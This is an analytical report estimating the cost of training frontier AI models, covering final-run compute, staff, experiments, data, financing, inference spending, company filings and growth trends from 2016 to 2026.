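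If Patel meant a final training run, his figure is three to five times the rough estimate for Astra. It would be more believable as a development cost, because experiments usually take several times as much computing as the final run.

Matsuoka's figure is closer, within a factor of two of the Astra calculation. In July 2026 he put the cost of a frontier run that year at about $1.5 billion, as an input to his scenarios for the AI industry rather than an estimate for a particular model.

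AI laboratories rarely give dollar figures for their training runs. Dario Amodei predicted a run costing close to a billion dollars for 2024. If he meant amortized cost, public estimates suggest he was early, since they put Grok 4 at only about half that amount in 2025.

### Much cheaper models

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about $32 million (22.6%) of MiniMax's $141 million and about $27 million (12.3%) of Z.ai's $216 million. Both are rental-type estimates, and each covers all the models the company released in about a year. Without its video generator, Hailuo, MiniMax's final runs would have cost about $17 million.

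Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. Matsuoka wrote the following month that it matched or beat leading closed models on tests of long coding and agent tasks. Assuming Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the estimate for Astra. That compute would cost $7 million at Grok 4's rate, or about $19 million with the lower utilization and the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese developers. Reinforcement learning would add to both figures.

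DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of $5.6 million, also based on chip rental prices, is lower still. Outside China, training the Swiss model Apertus took about 8.8 million chip-hours including overheads, which would cost $18 million at $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Release | FLOP | Cost of final run | Kind of cost | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept. 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | About $940 million | Rough, at Grok 4's cost per FLOP | FLOP from Our World in Data |
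| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 7.2 × 10^24 | $7–19 million | Rough, pre-training only | Parameters from Matsuoka, tokens assumed |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6.7 × 10^24 | $18 million | Rental | Developers' chip-hours, at $2 each |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490–500 million | Amortized (rental is similar) | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb. 2025 | Not used | About $390 million | Rental | Middle of Epoch AI's ranges |
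| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | Amortized | Epoch AI, FLOP disclosed by Meta |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | $20 million | Amortized | Epoch AI |

The cheap models don't show that a developer could have reached the frontier for $20 million, because companies that follow the leaders can skip many failed experiments, and some train on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, according to Denain and Wu. Matsuoka estimates that a frontier run costs about 40 times as much as reproducing the previous frontier's abilities on top of an open model. If the frontier run costs $1.5 billion, the figure he uses, reproducing those abilities would cost a little under $40 million.

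### Why the newest models have no figure

About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate of training computation, and many of those are the newest leading models, according to Our World in Data. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code. These details would help competitors, so the companies have little reason to publish them.

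Missing estimates make lists of the largest runs misleading. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the seven models with the highest estimates. Anthropic is not on the list, even though Epoch AI estimates that the company had computing capacity equal to 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, almost twice as much as xAI. Anthropic has probably trained models that belong on the list, but outsiders have no estimates for them.

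The public data also lag. In July 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's data up to that month and finds that the cost has grown about tenfold since GPT-4. That fits Grok 4's $500 million, so the data probably contained nothing more expensive.

When Epoch AI knows too little about the hardware or the model, it sometimes estimates training computation from benchmark scores. For example, to find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it looked for any that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring model known to exceed that threshold. This method can greatly overestimate the computation used to train an efficient model. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think, which has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks.

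### Reinforcement learning and scattered hardware

The size of the model and the amount of data determine how much computation pre-training takes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at each problem, software or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. The computation depends on the number of problems, the attempts per problem and the length of each attempt, and outsiders seldom know any of these.

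Chips also run less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because a model writes its answers one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilization for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5 to 20% but their appendix 1 to 10%, so even careful researchers have little evidence for this figure.

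The difference can greatly affect cost. If a developer performs a fifth of a model's operations in reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the rest at 40%, reinforcement learning takes half the chip-hours. An outsider who assumed 40% throughout would get the FLOP count right but underestimate the rental cost by 38%.

This matters for Astra because OpenAI credits the model's abilities to both large-scale pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark told reporters that the company pre-trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. (The article has "DBUs", apparently a misprint for GPUs.) Reinforcement learning may have used a different number. Clark also said that earlier models played a major role in supervising the training. Running those models takes additional computation, which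 a count of Astra's own training operations would leave out.

Training at several sites also makes it harder to tell how many chips a model used, because even a correct count of the chips at every site doesn't show which of them trained it. Epoch AI based its estimate of GPT-4.5's cluster partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. That estimate is too low if OpenAI also used chips elsewhere, and too high if some of the Arizona chips were doing other work. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to spread across sites, because the chips that generate the attempts need only periodic updates from the chips that adjust the parameters.

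## What compute-only figures leave out

The estimate of about $0.9 billion for training GPT-6 Astra covers computation for one run. OpenAI also paid the researchers who planned the run and bought computing time for their experiments, and it now pays for the chips that run the model for users. At the three companies with usable figures, final training runs accounted for only 10 to 23% of spending on R&D compute, which excludes salaries.

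What a figure omits depends partly on how it was calculated. An amortized cost leaves out buildings and loans, which a rental cost includes because a cloud company's hourly price has to cover them.

| Cost | In amortized cost? | In rental cost? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | No | No | 29–49% of development cost for four models from 2020 to 2023 (estimate) |
| Experiments, failed runs and other research computing | No | No | 77–90% of R&D compute spending at three companies in 2024–2025 (estimate) |
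| Training data | No | No | No reliable figure |
| Data-center buildings | No | Yes | About 20% of the up-front cost of a data center (reported, 2026) |
| Financing | No | Yes | About $11 million for GPT-4, at an assumed 10% a year |
| Serving users | No | No | About 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 (estimate) |

### Research staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, which was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

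Staff cost = contributors × share of a full-time job × annual pay × years of development

The researchers counted the contributors listed in each model's paper. Many of those people spent only some of their time on the model, so for every model except Gemini the researchers assumed between 5% and 80% of a full-time job per person, with a median of 20%. At the median, GPT-4's 284 contributors would equal about 57 full-time employees.

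The pay estimates average data from two salary websites. Base pay was $140,000 to $160,000 a year, and taxes and benefits added 25 to 40%. Company stock added $35,000 to $490,000. The median total was $330,000, so GPT-4's 57 full-time equivalents would have cost about $19 million a year. This figure covers researchers, engineers and their managers, but not operations or data-center staff.

Staff made up 29 to 49% of the four models' development costs, computing hardware 47 to 64%, and energy 2 to 6%. If hardware's share of GPT-4's development cost was in that range, the estimated $90 million of hardware value used up would put the total at $140 million to $190 million, in 2023 dollars.

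The paper's introduction and an appendix give the staff share without stock as 19 to 33%, but its results section gives 21 to 33%. Removing stock lowers the median pay to about $200,000, which would reduce a staff share of 29% to about 20%. That falls between the two lower bounds, so this check can't settle which is right, but the difference is too small to matter much.

Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, 49%, which the researchers think is unusually high. Google's cheaper chips make the hardware share small, and Gemini's paper lists 941 contributors. The researchers assumed that 428 of them each worked only about 1% of full time, but even that may be an overestimate.

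Epoch AI has used company accounts to break down the 2025 expenses of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Staff made up 25% of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and R&D compute, and 28% of Z.ai's. Both shares are just under Cottier and colleagues' earlier range, even though the staff figures seem to include employees outside research. Chinese salaries may be lower, and spending on research computing has probably grown faster than payrolls.

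Pay at the leading American companies now looks much higher than the study assumed. Anthropic, which has filed to go public, had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Reports on the filing don't give average pay, but they allow a rough calculation of its stock component.

In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors. Its "adjusted" operating profit, which excludes the cost of employees' stock and certain charitable donations, was 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. Those two costs must therefore have totaled about $3.1 billion. Donations were about $2 billion of that, which leaves $1.1 billion of stock for the quarter, or roughly $830,000 a year per employee. The median pay in Cottier and colleagues' study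 included only about $130,000 of stock.

This is an average for all employees, so a researcher may get more or less. It is also an accounting expense that depends on what Anthropic's shares were worth when the company granted them. But applying the 2024 study's pay assumptions to a frontier model from 2026 would probably underestimate its staff cost by a lot.

### Experiments and failed runs

To get from the final run to the whole project, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the computation by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. They had four pieces of evidence for this range:

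- Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14% as much computation as the main run. The real total was almost certainly higher, since this leaves out failures and other experiments.
- The developers of BLOOM used about 63% of their computation on smaller models, which implies a factor of 2.7.
- OPT-175B's developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- Across Meta's AI systems, one estimate gave one unit of experimentation for every two units of training, with some repeated training counted in the second category.

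All of this evidence is from 2022 or earlier. In March 2026, Denain and Wu published a comparison based on newer spending, and all three companies in it fall outside the 1.2 to 4 range.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | R&D compute divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion (estimated) | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | Oct. 2024–Sept. 2025 | $141 million (disclosed) | 22.6% | 4.4 |
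| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million (disclosed) | 12.3% | 8.1 |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took R&D compute spending from the documents each company published when it went public. They then listed the models each company released in a period starting three months later, because a company pays for a model's computation before releasing it. For each model, they estimated the cost of renting chips for the final training run at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the price, the chips' utilization and any unknown FLOP counts.

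The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't disclose enough for a precise estimate of the model's training cost, which could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, final runs would account for 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%. This calculation understates the share because it removes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the total.

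MiniMax's total may also be too low. Epoch AI's breakdown of expenses lists $142 million of R&D compute for the first three quarters of 2025, almost exactly what Denain and Wu give for four quarters. If the three-quarter figure is right, the four-quarter total omits three months of spending, and the share for final runs is too high. That share would be about 17% if MiniMax spent the same amount every quarter.

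Z.ai's total includes fees to outside computing providers but not the hardware that Z.ai owns, so the true share for final runs is probably below 12.3%. However, by Epoch AI's figures, Z.ai spent $183 million of the $216 million total in the first half of 2025. If much of the research behind its models took place in 2024, when it was spending far less, final runs were a larger share of those models' development spending than of the total.

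The results still show that final runs are a minority of spending, and none of these problems is big enough to reverse that. They differ from Cottier and colleagues' findings partly because the older factor covers the work on one model, whereas Denain and Wu count all of a company's R&D compute, some of which will benefit later models. Multiplying GPT-6 Astra's cost by ten would include the cost of research that also served other products.

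The ratio of the total to the final run also differs between dollars and operations. Chips often sit idle between experiments or work on jobs that fail, while engineers try to keep them busy during a final run. Suppose experiments take 90% of the money but use the chips half as efficiently as the final run. The final run then accounts for 18% of the operations, and the ratio falls from 10 in dollars to 5.5 in operations.

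A factor of 2.2 probably understates the experiments behind a frontier model today, but there isn't enough evidence to say by how much. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because they have only three companies to compare, with wide uncertainty about each.

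### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The figure that DeepSeek published for V3 in December 2024 is a correct answer to a narrow question. The company's technical report divides the work into three parts, all on Nvidia H800 chips:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.664 million | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
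| **Total** | **2.788 million** | **$5.576 million** |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. At the $1.50 to $3 that Denain and Wu use, the same run would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 chips, which would have finished the work in 57 days. Buying that many chips with their servers and network would have cost about $90 million to $120 million at the H100 prices used above for Llama 3.1. (The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, but slower memory and connections.)

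DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The total also excludes salaries. Many people nevertheless took it as the cost of building V3, or even all of the company's technology. Much of the attention came in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, but the figure doesn't include the additional training for R1.

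The misreading led people to compare different kinds of cost. OpenAI's estimated spending on R&D compute in 2024 was about 900 times DeepSeek's figure, but OpenAI's total covers a year of research and several models. A fairer comparison is with the rental cost of another final training run, such as the $62 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which was still 11 times DeepSeek's figure.

Most of that difference comes from V3's design. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, and DeepSeek and Meta trained their models on similar amounts of text. V3 therefore needed about a tenth of the computation. That made it unusually cheap to train for its abilities, but it doesn't show that a company could have developed V3 for $5.6 million.

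DeepSeek's spending on the rest of the work is unknown. If its final run took the same share of R&D compute as at the three companies above, its total R&D compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million. This estimate assumes that V3 was the company's only final run in the period, and it excludes staff costs.

### Training data

Neither Cottier and colleagues' estimate of development cost nor any of the compute measures includes the price of acquiring data, such as payments to publishers and outside contractors. R&D compute does include the chip time used when a model generates training examples, and staff costs include the pay of employees who write or check examples.

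Few companies publish what they pay for data. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $86 million on things other than compute and staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $48 million in the first half. Those sums probably include any data the companies bought, along with marketing, offices and other expenses, so they are rough upper limits on data spending and too high to be useful as estimates.

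Legal costs can also be large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covers the publisher HarperCollins, among others, according to a filing cited by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The payment compensates authors and publishers for past copying, so it isn't a market price for training data, and assigning it to a single model would make little sense. But it is several times the cost of most training runs for which estimates exist.

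### Buildings and financing

Chips and other equipment account for about 80% of the cost of a data center, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The remaining 20% equals a quarter of the equipment cost. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $765 million to acquire, so the building and its power and cooling systems would add about $190 million.

A single training run accounts for only a small share of a building's cost. Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease on a data-center campus in Kentucky, according to capefearadvisors, so 20 years is a reasonable guess at how long a data center remains useful. Spread evenly over that time, a $190 million building would add only $2.5 million to the cost of a 95-day run.

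Financing matters more, because someone has to pay for the chips before they bring in revenue. By the calculation above, GPT-4's 25,000 chips and their share of the cluster were worth about $435 million when training began. If lenders and investors required a return of 10% a year, financing that amount for 95 days would cost $11 million. Adding the building and this financing cost raises the amortized estimate from $39 million to about $53 million, which is a third of the way to the rental estimate of about $80 million. The cloud company's staff, idle chips and profit could account for the rest.

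Renting can keep these costs out of an AI company's capital expenditure. Anthropic's capital expenditure was just $482 million in the first half of 2026, Tully reports, because other companies owned most of the buildings and chips it used. Anthropic paid for them through its computing bills.

Under a new program, Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the land, buildings and power, and Anthropic will take on more of the equipment costs. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent over five years at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Suppliers may also provide financing, including up to $42 billion from Broadcom, which makes chips for Google. As Anthropic moves to these arrangements, purchases and loan payments will make up more of its computing costs, and comparing its rental bills from year to year will miss some of the growth.

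### Serving users

A company pays for a final training run once, but it pays for inference, the computing that runs the model, every time someone uses it. Cloud contracts and company accounts often combine training and inference costs, since the same chips can do either job.

Epoch AI has separated the two for three companies, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan.–Sept. 2025 | Z.ai, Jan.–June 2025 |
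|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included in staff | 86 | 48 |
| **Total expenses** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The Chinese companies disclosed their figures, but Anthropic's come from press reports in December 2025, before the year ended. Epoch AI worked out the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that the other 60% of revenue went to running the models.

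These estimates are fairly close to the figures in the company's later filing. Sacra reports that Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic上半年平均每天亏30亿*, gives its compute and infrastructure expense as $7.3 billion, citing The Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI's two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion, 7% less. The filing supports Epoch AI's total, but it doesn't confirm that 60% of the compute was for R&D.

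### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This sum covers both R&D and serving customers. The company's R&D expense for the same six months was $9.74 billion, according to a chart in R&D World. R&D expense normally includes researchers' pay and other research costs as well as computing.

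Anthropic's R&D and compute figures overlap, so adding them would count some spending twice. They total $18.685 billion, but the company's revenue of $16.286 billion and operating loss of $693 million imply total operating expenses of $16.979 billion. At least $1.7 billion must therefore be compute used for R&D and included in both figures. The overlap could be as large as $8.945 billion, which is all of the smaller figure.

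The 2025 estimates don't narrow this range. Inference cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue that year. At that rate, revenue from the first half of 2026 would have required $9.8 billion of inference, more than Anthropic spent on all compute, so the inference cost per dollar of revenue must have fallen considerably. The R&D share of compute may still have fallen from 60%, since revenue grew fourteenfold and compute spending only fourfold.

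An amended filing in November added the third quarter, when compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion, more than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase came from higher prices. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed its lower profit margin mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. The number of chip-hours it used may therefore have grown more slowly than its spending.

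Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half had almost nothing to do with training. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, recorded because financial instruments it had issued to investors became more valuable. Its operating loss was less than 1% of the net loss.

Figures for future contracts are also easy to mistake for current costs. Citing the October filing, Forlini reports commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure. The amended filing a week later listed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases. About half of that is due before 2031 and nearly all of the rest by 2045. None of it is reserved for training.

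### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, but its audited results for 2025 reached the press in June 2026. According to capefearadvisors, the technology writer Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, mostly because of the same kind of accounting charge that Anthropic had.

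The reported figures don't separate training from serving. About half of the costs, or $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Epoch AI describes the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 as roughly triple its 2025 budget, which would make the 2025 budget about $17 billion as well. The two figures don't cover exactly the same spending, because OpenAI also rents computing from other companies and may pay Microsoft for other things.

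Epoch AI estimates that R&D took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and more than half in 2024. Half of the $17 billion spent on compute in 2025 is a little over $8 billion, or a quarter of the company's total costs. That would be about two thirds more than the estimated $5 billion spent on R&D compute in 2024. Total compute spending grew faster because of the cost of serving users.

### Growth in compute spending

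Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, $7.3 billion in 2025, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. The 2025 figure is 17 times the 2023 figure, which is consistent with fourfold annual growth.

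These growth rates are for the companies' computing bills for training and serving combined, so the cost of developing models may be growing at a different pace. OpenAI's R&D compute apparently grew more slowly than its total in 2025, as calculated above.

Spending also grows more slowly than computing capacity when chips deliver more computing per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is growth of about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for spending.

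OpenAI is still the larger buyer. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, nearly 60% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed. If Anthropic's spending then quadrupled each year and OpenAI's tripled, Anthropic would catch up in about two years. But Anthropic has contracted to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, only 1.8 times its recent annual rate. That could mean its growth will slow, or that it still has to sign contracts for much of the compute it will use.

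### Choosing a figure

The best figure depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Figure to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did one model take more to train than another? | Final run, with the same measure for both | $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $62 million for Llama 3.1 405B (rental) |
| What did it take to create a model? | Development cost | $140–190 million for GPT-4 (rough estimate, 2023 dollars) |
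| What does it cost to keep developing frontier models? | A year's R&D compute, plus research staff | $5 billion of compute at OpenAI in 2024 (estimate, without staff) |
| Does the company earn enough to cover its costs? | Operating profit or loss | $693 million loss at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 (disclosed) |

There are good reasons to quote the cost of the final training run alone, as long as it is labeled that way. The final run belongs to one model, whereas a failed experiment may help several later ones, and any way of splitting its cost among them is arbitrary. Outsiders can also estimate the cost of a final run more reliably than the cost of the rest of the project. Cottier and colleagues have estimated full development costs for four models, but they don't recommend that measure as the default until there is better evidence about how companies develop models.

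The cost of the final run also matters for competition, because a rival that can skip much of the research may spend closer to that amount than to the first developer's total. It would still need staff, data and some experiments of its own.

The cost of a final training run is a poor guide to a company's budget, especially if the run's share of spending changes. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion goes to R&D in 2026, as in 2025, Astra's final run would account for roughly 4% of that R&D spending. In 2024, OpenAI's final runs took nearly 10% of its R&D compute. The comparison is incomplete because the 2026 figure covers only Astra, and OpenAI has trained other models this year. But if the share has fallen, research spending has grown faster than the cost of individual runs.

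## How fast training costs grow and when they reach billions

The amortized cost of training the largest AI models grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, and the few estimates for later models suggest a similar or somewhat faster pace. At 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a final training run rises tenfold in a little over two and a half years. The first $1 billion run would come in 2026, the first $10 billion one in late 2028 and the first $100 billion one in 2031. A slightly different growth rate would move the later dates by a year or more.

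### More computation at a lower price

Training costs rise because developers use more computation each year. They rise more slowly than computation does, because each dollar also buys more of it:

cost growth = growth in computation / growth in computation per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $40 million in March 2023, while training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $500 million in July 2025 (both costs are amortized and in 2023 dollars). Between the two models, computation grew 24-fold, but cost grew about 12.5-fold because each dollar bought 1.9 times as many operations. Per year, computation grew 3.9-fold, computation per dollar 1.3-fold and cost 3.0-fold.

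Two models are too few to establish a trend, since either one could be unusual for its time.

### Measuring the trend since 2016

Cottier and colleagues used 41 models, each among the top ten by training computation at its release. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's amortized hardware and energy cost against its publication date, which assumes that costs grow by a constant factor each year. The slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so costs multiplied by 10^0.38, or about 2.4, each year. The 90% confidence interval for this factor runs from 2.0 to 2.9, which means costs doubled every 8 to 12 months.

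Publication date explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of training cost, so the trend describes models as a group much better than it predicts the cost of any one model.

The growth rate hardly changed when the researchers used the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10, or when they assumed that chips lose value faster or slower. Rental and acquisition costs both grew 2.5-fold a year. Costs grew more slowly, however, when the researchers kept only the 20% of models furthest above the general trend in computation, which removed many of the early models.

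Published versions of the result differ slightly. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarized the first version of the study, which had 45 models and a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The headline of a related page, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024), implies that costs grow 2.8-fold a year. At 2.4-fold a year, costs double every nine and a half months.

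Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs makes a bigger difference. The remaining 22 models show growth of 3.0-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 3.7, and they also fit the line better. (The study's text gives 2.9. The slope is 0.47 orders of magnitude, which is 2.95-fold, so both are reasonable roundings.)

The chip prices in the study probably explain most of this. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,699 in 2016, its A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, and its H100 cost about $30,000 by 2023. But the study's cost estimates for Google's TPUs stay between $5,000 and $5,500 for all four generations. Models trained on TPUs therefore look increasingly cheap compared with those trained on GPUs, which flattens the combined trend. If the later TPUs cost Google more than the study estimates, the 2.4-fold figure is too low. However, Epoch AI's newer estimate for the TPU v4 is $3,400, which is lower than the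 study's.

### Where the 3.5-fold figure comes from

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give a higher figure in *Sovereign by necessity*, writing that the amortized cost of frontier runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They put the growth since 2016 at 2.4-fold a year. They credit both figures to Epoch AI's cost modeling and cite its dashboard of trends for the 3.5-fold figure.

The November 2026 version of that dashboard, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, gives the 3.5-fold rate in a single sentence, without an error range, a list of models, a method or a starting date. The 2020 starting date may come from a sentence shortly before it, about the computation used for frontier language models since that year.

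Epoch AI may have calculated its 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs by dividing two other growth rates instead of fitting a line to cost estimates. The dashboard shows training computation growing 5-fold a year since 2020 and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 3.4, or 3.6 with the older price-performance rate of 1.38. If Epoch AI used this method, the 3.5 figure adds no new evidence about what developers spent.

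For large language models since 2020, growth of about threefold a year fits the cost estimates better than either published rate, 3.5-fold or 2.4-fold. GPT-3 cost an estimated $2 million in May 2020, and Grok 4 cost an estimated $500 million. That is growth of 2.9-fold a year, almost the same as for the GPU-trained models in the earlier study. Grok 4 would have cost $1.2 billion if costs had grown 3.5-fold a year from GPT-3, and only about $180 million at 2.4-fold.

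### Why costs grow more slowly than computation

Estimates of how fast computation grows depend on which models they cover:

- For notable models of all kinds, it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI.
- For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI puts the growth at 4.2-fold.
- For frontier language models since 2020, it is about 5-fold, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI.

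The middle estimate, that computation grew 4.2-fold a year, covers roughly the same kind of models as the 2.4-fold cost trend. Together, the two figures imply that computation per dollar grew about 1.75-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues used 1.38-fold a year for the improvement in chips' price-performance, which alone would have left costs growing 3.0-fold a year. Better price-performance, measured this way, therefore explains only part of the gap between growth in computation and growth in cost.

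Most of the rest probably comes from the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The 1.38-fold rate is for 32-bit arithmetic. Over the same years, developers moved much of their training to 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia added circuits that process them quickly. The P100 could perform 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the A100, released almost four years later, could perform 312 trillion. At the prices above, 16-bit performance per dollar rose about 6-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues note that such one-time gains would make their rate faster, but did not estimate by how much.

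Developers also got more out of each chip. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI has data, utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, although the interval of 1.0 to 1.2 includes no improvement.

Multiplying 1.6 by 1.1 gives 1.76, almost exactly the growth in computation per dollar needed to explain the cost trend. The data are too limited to support such a close match, since the first factor comes from just two chips and the samples of models differ. Cheap TPUs also account for some of the gap, and their effect overlaps with the other two factors.

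Epoch AI's breakdown of computation growth offers another check on the cost trend. Since 2018, chip speed has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips per run 1.69-fold, and the length of runs 1.53-fold. (The product is 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth in computation, because some models lack data for one or more of these factors.) Chip-hours, the product of the last two, grew about 2.6-fold a year, close to the growth in cost. An hour on a typical frontier chip therefore cost about the same from year to year, even as chips got faster.

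A training run that lasts twice as long on the same chips performs twice as many operations and uses up about twice as much of the hardware's value, so the hardware cost per operation stays about the same. But longer runs let a developer do more computation with a given cluster, so they should slow the growth of acquisition costs. Using an estimate available at the time that training times were growing 1.2-fold a year, Cottier and colleagues expected acquisition costs to grow 2.0-fold a year (2.4 divided by 1.2), but they measured 2.5-fold. They attribute the difference to the two analyses covering different models.

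The gap between the growth of computation and the growth of cost is easier to explain for recent years. The newer price-performance rate of 1.49 is based on what companies spent on AI chips. Dividing the fivefold growth in computation by this rate gives 3.4, which is slightly above the threefold growth in the cost estimates but within the uncertainty of both figures.

Chips' performance per dollar improves unevenly, however. According to Epoch AI, it barely changed from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a year without a better chip, training costs grow almost as fast as the computation used.

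### Records come in jumps

The trend line also doesn't show how irregularly the highest cost has risen. This table lists every model in Epoch AI's cost data that was the most expensive yet when it was released. The figures are estimated amortized costs in 2023 dollars.

| Model | Release | Cost | Increase over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google's translation model) | Sept. 2016 | $200,000 | – |
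| AlphaGo Zero (plays Go) | Oct. 2017 | $600,000 | 3-fold |
| OpenAI Five (plays a video game) | Dec. 2019 | $4 million | 7-fold |
| GPT-3.5 | Nov. 2022 | $5 million | 1.25-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | 8-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | $50 million | 1.25-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million | 10-fold |

The record training cost grew 2.4-fold a year from the first model to the last, the same as the regression result. But it barely moved for three years after OpenAI Five, then jumped 8-fold in four months. Any growth rate based on two models therefore depends on where in this pattern the first one falls. Growth up to Grok 4 is almost 6-fold a year when measured from GPT-3.5, but 2.4-fold when measured from OpenAI Five, three years earlier.

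Tracking one company's models can mislead in the same way. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) follows OpenAI's main language models from GPT-2, which cost $43,000 in 2019, to GPT-4.5, which cost about $500 million in 2025. The cost grew 4.8-fold a year, twice the trend. But GPT-2 was cheap for its time, since OpenAI Five cost an estimated $4 million the same year.

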